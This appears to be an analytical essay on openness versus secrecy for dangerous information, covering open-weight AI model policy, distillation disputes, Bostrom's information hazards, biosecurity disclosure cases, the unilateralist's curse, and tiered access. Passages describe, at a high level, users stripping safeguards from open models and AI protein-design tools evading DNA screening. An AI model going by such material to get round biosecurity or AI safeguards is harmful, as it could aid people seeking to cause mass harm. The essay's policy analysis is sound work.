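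Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter in a statement Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called models of this kind without dangerous capabilities "a public good" that costs nothing beyond the computing needed to run it. He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models because most of those likely to misuse the models are not legitimate American businesses. Instead, he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

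He disagrees with the signatories about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and his main example is biology. A capable model might help somebody make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants tests to settle such questions before release. For an open-weight model, a useful test has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards, so the model's refusals aren't enough to show that it is safe to release.

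Masnick (2026) argues in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Amodei opposes a ban while asking for measures that would have much the same effect. He points out that compulsory tests can become a formality that only the largest companies can afford. Amodei had partly met this objection by welcoming proposals that fully exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Masnick also says that Amodei offers little evidence that AI differs from other software, where openness has led to quicker repairs. But quicker repairs don't help much if the people who pose the danger can keep the old version.

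*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a model's demonstrated safety and its context of use. Siegel similarly asks whether an open model adds meaningful risk "beyond what is already available". By that test, publishing a model adds little risk if it is no better than last year's open models, but a good deal if it is six months ahead of other open models in a dangerous skill.

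Alexander is neutral on open weights, which is rare in this dispute. He values the independence they give people, but doubts that they can last, because anyone can retrain a downloaded model to commit crimes. Still, he doesn't want to put political effort into banning them now. He expects misuse to begin with damage that society can survive, such as expensive hacks, after which governments will act very quickly. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but even there he expects some warning, because he thinks AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective.

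He raises the best objection to this himself, which is that attacks with biological weapons are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a large attack might come without a smaller one first. Another difficulty is that a ban after the first disaster could stop new releases and shut down commercial hosts, but it couldn't recall the copies people already had. Waiting is safe only if the models already published by then can't do intolerable harm, even once they become cheap to run.

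### Distillation and the "expensive" half

Brand's paradox also applies to closed models, because their developers have to sell the models' answers. A rival can buy those answers and, without ever seeing the weights, train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Customers pay for the answers because they are valuable, but each answer sold also gives away a little of what made the model valuable.

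Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes how this could hurt the labs' business. Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that others then distil into cheap commodities. If free alternatives become good enough, the labs may never recover the cost of the first copy. Fluegelman had the same problem with the kid in San Diego on a much smaller scale, though people who distil a model have to buy a lot of answers and pay for a training run.

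Developers have responded by guarding their outputs and accusing their rivals. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* mentions OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek stole the normally hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, and suggests that fear of distillation led Google to hide Gemini's reasoning. In June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet known. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the practice theft and threatened sanctions.

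Masnick, writing on Techdirt (2026), calls that nonsense. He regards distillation as learning from what others produced, and notes that the leading labs trained their own models on whatever text they could get, including, in Anthropic's case, pirated books. The inconsistency is embarrassing, but it doesn't show that distillation is acceptable, because both practices could be wrong. The July letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal technique and would use "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying. Amodei says he wants the same thing, so they disagree about which distillation counts as unlawful.

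Masnick also argues that a crackdown would add nothing to safety, since tests would catch a dangerous model however its developer had trained it. That is a strong reply to concerns about misuse by criminals, but Amodei supports the crackdown mainly because distillation lets China build better models than its supply of chips would otherwise allow, and he fears what an authoritarian government could do with them. A safety test before public release wouldn't catch a model that a government trains in secret for its army. Masnick is still right that the crackdown would protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, whatever its purpose.

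How much open models owe to distillation remains unclear. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary (佘, 2026), reports that Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own changes to the model's design. K3.1 Pro improved further after American labs had strengthened their defences, which the commentary treats as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. The improvement is evidence against complete dependence, though the defences may not have stopped all distillation. Amodei estimates that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American leaders but not past them.

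## Judging the saying in arguments over withholding dangerous information

Much of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's catalogue of ways true information can do harm. Bostrom starts by granting that nearly everyone favours spreading knowledge. Even a creationist who wants evolution out of the classroom objects to it because he thinks it is false. But people also accept many exceptions, such as keeping some facts from juries or protecting trade secrets. These exceptions show that a person can value knowledge highly and still reject the duty claim as a general rule. Bostrom doesn't weigh the harms in his catalogue against the benefits of openness, so it doesn't establish what should be published.

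Hardly anyone in this dispute quotes Brand. Biologists and AI researchers have reached similar arguments from their own cases, and they disagree about as much as the programmers did in 1984. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts for *Anonymous answers*. One wanted people to discuss threats more openly to reduce the risk, while another would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary.

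### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for specific information that creates a risk if it spreads, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. This is the closest case to Brand's, because a sequence is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. But the claim that information leaks is weak while few people have the file, and a sequence on one laboratory's computer may stay there for years.

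An idea hazard can do harm without any file being released. Bostrom's example is the thought of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs to work out the details. Even a demonstration that something is possible can help. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He resolved to tell nobody, but he assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, the staff of *The Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it. So ideas may well get out whatever their holders do, because other people can think of them too, and the cost of copying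 has little to do with that.

With an attention hazard, the information is already public and the harm comes from pointing it out. An attacker has to search through many possible ways to hurt people to find one that works, and a well-meant warning can shorten that search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that al-Qaeda began its bioweapons programme because American officials seemed so worried about bioterrorism. "It's already out there" is therefore a weaker excuse for repeating dangerous information than it sounds, even when it is true.

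Bostrom concedes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire. An adversary who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth having. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, which he calls rather dull. It became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### The case for openness

The most common argument for publishing is that somebody else will find the information anyway. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated animals. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people worried that someone could use the same method to defeat the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without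 realising the danger. Two scientists from the researchers' institution said the result had been predictable.

Lewis and colleagues reply that it matters who the "somebody else" is. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, such as governments with weapons programmes, they probably already know an easily discovered fact or soon will, so publishing it helps them little. But if there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery alone. Even if the mousepox result was obvious to virologists, for example, publishing it could have told a terrorist something new.

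Secrecy can also hamper people who are trying to prevent harm. In 2013, researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no known treatment. But this limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment, and made it harder to discover that the researchers were mistaken. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

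This is Lewis and colleagues' best case against withholding, though it doesn't show that the discoverers should have made the sequence public. A few well-equipped laboratories found the mistake, and the discoverers could have sent them the material at the start. Lewis and colleagues favour "at least limited" disclosure here, partly because they think the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe. For mousepox, where the worst outcome was a smallpox epidemic that vaccines couldn't stop, they would demand much stronger reasons for disclosure. Even there, publication had the benefit of prompting work on drugs that don't depend on the vaccine.

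The argument that suppression draws attention fits research on H5N1 bird flu, which has killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the virus contagious between mammals. An American advisory board then recommended against publishing the work, and the dispute soon involved two governments and the World Health Organization. Anyone looking for a dangerous line of research could have learned of this one from the news.

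The failure of public, late attempts at suppression is a poor guide to whether quiet, early ones work. After the mousepox paper, there were stories of researchers who had made a worrying virus, destroyed their stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, nobody outside those laboratories knows what they found. People remember *Spycatcher* because the ban failed, and they can't cite secrets they never learned. For this reason, Lewis and colleagues want researchers to consider the danger before they start, when they can still change the experiment or drop it.

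Lewis and colleagues also reject the usual single scale from openness to secrecy. They think it is better to ask which way of disclosing information most helps the people guarding against harm, compared with the people who might cause it. Bird flu shows the problem with a single scale, because keeping the mutations secret reduces the danger from people but increases the danger from nature. Publishing them could help someone build a dangerous virus, but the virus might also evolve them on its own, and health officials can watch for them only if they know what they are.

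### What cheap copying does to a mistake

Brand's observation about copying also supports caution, because cheap copying makes publishing dangerous information as hard to undo as releasing model weights. A person who wrongly withholds information can usually publish it later, though waiting has drawbacks too, as the botulinum case shows.

Irreversible decisions are especially risky when many people can each take them alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider several people who could each publish something and who all care only about the common good. Each person's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error. If publication would do harm, each person has some chance of making an error large enough to think it would do good. The formula for leaks also gives the chance that at least one of them publishes, although here nobody is careless or malicious. With ten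 people and a 10 per cent chance each, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues call the problem the unilateralist's curse. In their main example, each person's error in estimating the value of publishing follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the actual harm from publishing is also 1. One person publishes wrongly about 16 per cent of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent.

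The 65 per cent depends on the ten people judging independently. If they think so much alike that either all or none would publish, the chance that someone publishes drops to 10 per cent. If exactly one of them was always going to publish, and each was equally likely to be that person, it rises to 100 per cent. The chance is probably below 65 per cent for colleagues who have had the same training and read the same papers, but their agreement is also a weaker check, because they may all be making the same mistake.

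The calculation also assumes that the holders don't adjust for the curse. A scientist who knows that nine equally competent people have kept quiet has a reason to doubt her own judgement. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that it is a mistake to treat the curse as a trap even for agents who allow for it. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, each of four people should publish only if the estimated benefit is above 1, instead of above zero. People can also agree to decide together. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines the next year. Consulting people about a secret is harder, since it may mean telling them the secret.

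*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that history owes much to those who resisted it, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They accept that following their principle might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, since most people with access would presumably have voted against it. This is a good objection to deferring to the group about everything. But Tubman and Schindler didn't publish instructions for doing harm, and their successes are little help in judging whether a lone biologist should publish them. The post accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, though it treats well-meaning individuals as a minor part of that danger.

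Even a secret that will certainly get out may be worth keeping for a while. Suppose the 10 per cent is each person's chance of publishing in any one year. Ten people will then keep the secret for about eleven months on average, and five people for nearly two years. After five years it will almost certainly be out if ten people know it, and very probably if five do. The leak claim is right about the eventual outcome in both cases, but telling five people instead of ten delays publication by nearly a year on average.

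Bostrom describes how a country can make a lasting strategy out of such delays. It expects its military discoveries to reach its enemies but keeps making new ones, and so stays a few steps ahead. He also warns that secrets may leak faster as the lead grows. In that case, rushing ahead might give both sides more destructive weapons sooner without making the leader any safer.

### Sharing with some people first

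Companies that make DNA to order check customers' orders for dangerous sequences as a safeguard against biological weapons. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft began to study whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat this screening. In computer-based tests, the tools produced altered versions of dangerous proteins that the screening systems missed.

In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), Horvitz explains that he and his colleagues followed the computer security custom of keeping a flaw quiet until there is a fix. They worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others on better screening. They published their results in *Science* in October 2025, only after the fixes were widely in use. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, *Science* had rejected the first version because it was too vague for other scientists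 to reproduce the work.

The solution was tiered access, in which people can see more or less of the material depending on who they are and why they want it. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want them must give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of experts decides whether to grant access. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Material can be released later if the danger passes. Microsoft gave the non-profit an endowment to keep the arrangement going.

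This arrangement treats Bostrom's types of hazard differently. The idea hazard, that AI-designed proteins got past the screening, is now public, but the companies had better screening by the time Microsoft announced it. The material that poses a data hazard is available only to people the committee approves. Those scientists can check the work, which they couldn't have done with the vague first version. But a critic without a university post may find approval hard to get, and each person approved is one more who could leak the material. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal to extend the method to biological AI tools themselves, restricting the use of each according to its risk.

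Anthropic restricted a whole model for a similar reason. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic first gave the model to companies such as Apple and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers used them. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

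Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. It treated this forecast as a deadline for repairs, though someone who wanted the model published could have used the same forecast to argue that withholding it was pointless.

The value of the delay depends on how quickly the flaws are fixed. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws was now slower than finding them. Until somebody fixes them, 10,000 known flaws are themselves a data hazard. The programme also left out most defenders. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations but thought that hundreds of thousands would need tools this good.

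The restriction didn't keep everyone out either. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that an unauthorised group, one of whose members worked for an Anthropic contractor, had been using Mythos Preview since its release, though not for cyberattacks. This is good evidence that access will leak when it passes through dozens of organisations and their suppliers. But the report described people using the model, not taking its weights, and a company can cut off access to a model it hosts. In June, Anthropic cut off all customers from two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the American government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* explains that it had to switch the models off for everyone to comply.

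### Whether AI safety researchers should publish their ideas

AI safety researchers face the problem in their own work, because an insight into how AI models function may help someone build a more powerful one. Some think researchers should share almost no ideas about AI outside a small, trusted circle. They reason that far more people are trying to make AI powerful than to make it safe, so a published idea will usually help the larger group more. They apply this even to ideas that are already public, since discussing those ideas again might draw the attention of people who had overlooked them.

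The AI safety company Conjecture turned a milder version of this view into a written policy in 2022. It sorted projects into secret, private and public, and kept a list of everyone who knew about each secret one. It did this because even a group of reliable people is likely to leak a secret if the group is large enough. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 74 per cent. The policy even covered the fact that Conjecture was using a published technique to train models faster, because disclosing this could draw attention to the technique.

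Conjecture required every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders to agree before making a private project public. This protects against the unilateralist's curse but creates the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one person can block a decision, the most pessimistic person decides. If ten members judge independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paper, at least one will object about 65 per cent of the time.

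Beren (2023) argues in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* that such caution also makes researchers worse at judging their own ideas. Beren, who works in the field, had often heard people call an idea dangerous, then learned what it was and found that it had been in the literature for years, with mixed results. They hadn't searched the literature properly because they never meant to pursue the idea, and nobody could correct them because they wouldn't say what it was. Having a dangerous secret also made them look clever and responsible. Leaders could use secret reasons to avoid questions about their decisions.

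People often suggest letting a few trusted experts assess such ideas in private. Beren doubts that the experts could keep up, or that most good ideas would come from people who were already known and trusted. Einstein was a patent clerk when he did his early work, and could not have done it if a few professors had kept physics to themselves.

His evidence is his own experience with ideas that people eventually told him, and the ones they kept to themselves might have been better. But other researchers make the related point that AI developers hear far more ideas than they can try, and ignore most of them until somebody shows that they work. If so, publishing an idea usually gives away little unless it comes with proof that it works, which may give away a lot.

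Beren would still keep some things secret, such as a new technique that made training a hundred times faster. He would call an idea an infohazard only if it isn't already known, has no use for safety, and there is strong evidence that it makes AI substantially more capable and works on real systems at scale. Lewis and colleagues reverse this burden of proof, because underestimating a biological danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. Their rule makes sense for a virus that could start a pandemic, but less sense for untested ideas about training AI, most of which fail. Beren's rule is hard to apply, though, because cautious researchers would have to do the work they were afraid of speeding up to find out whether an idea works at scale.
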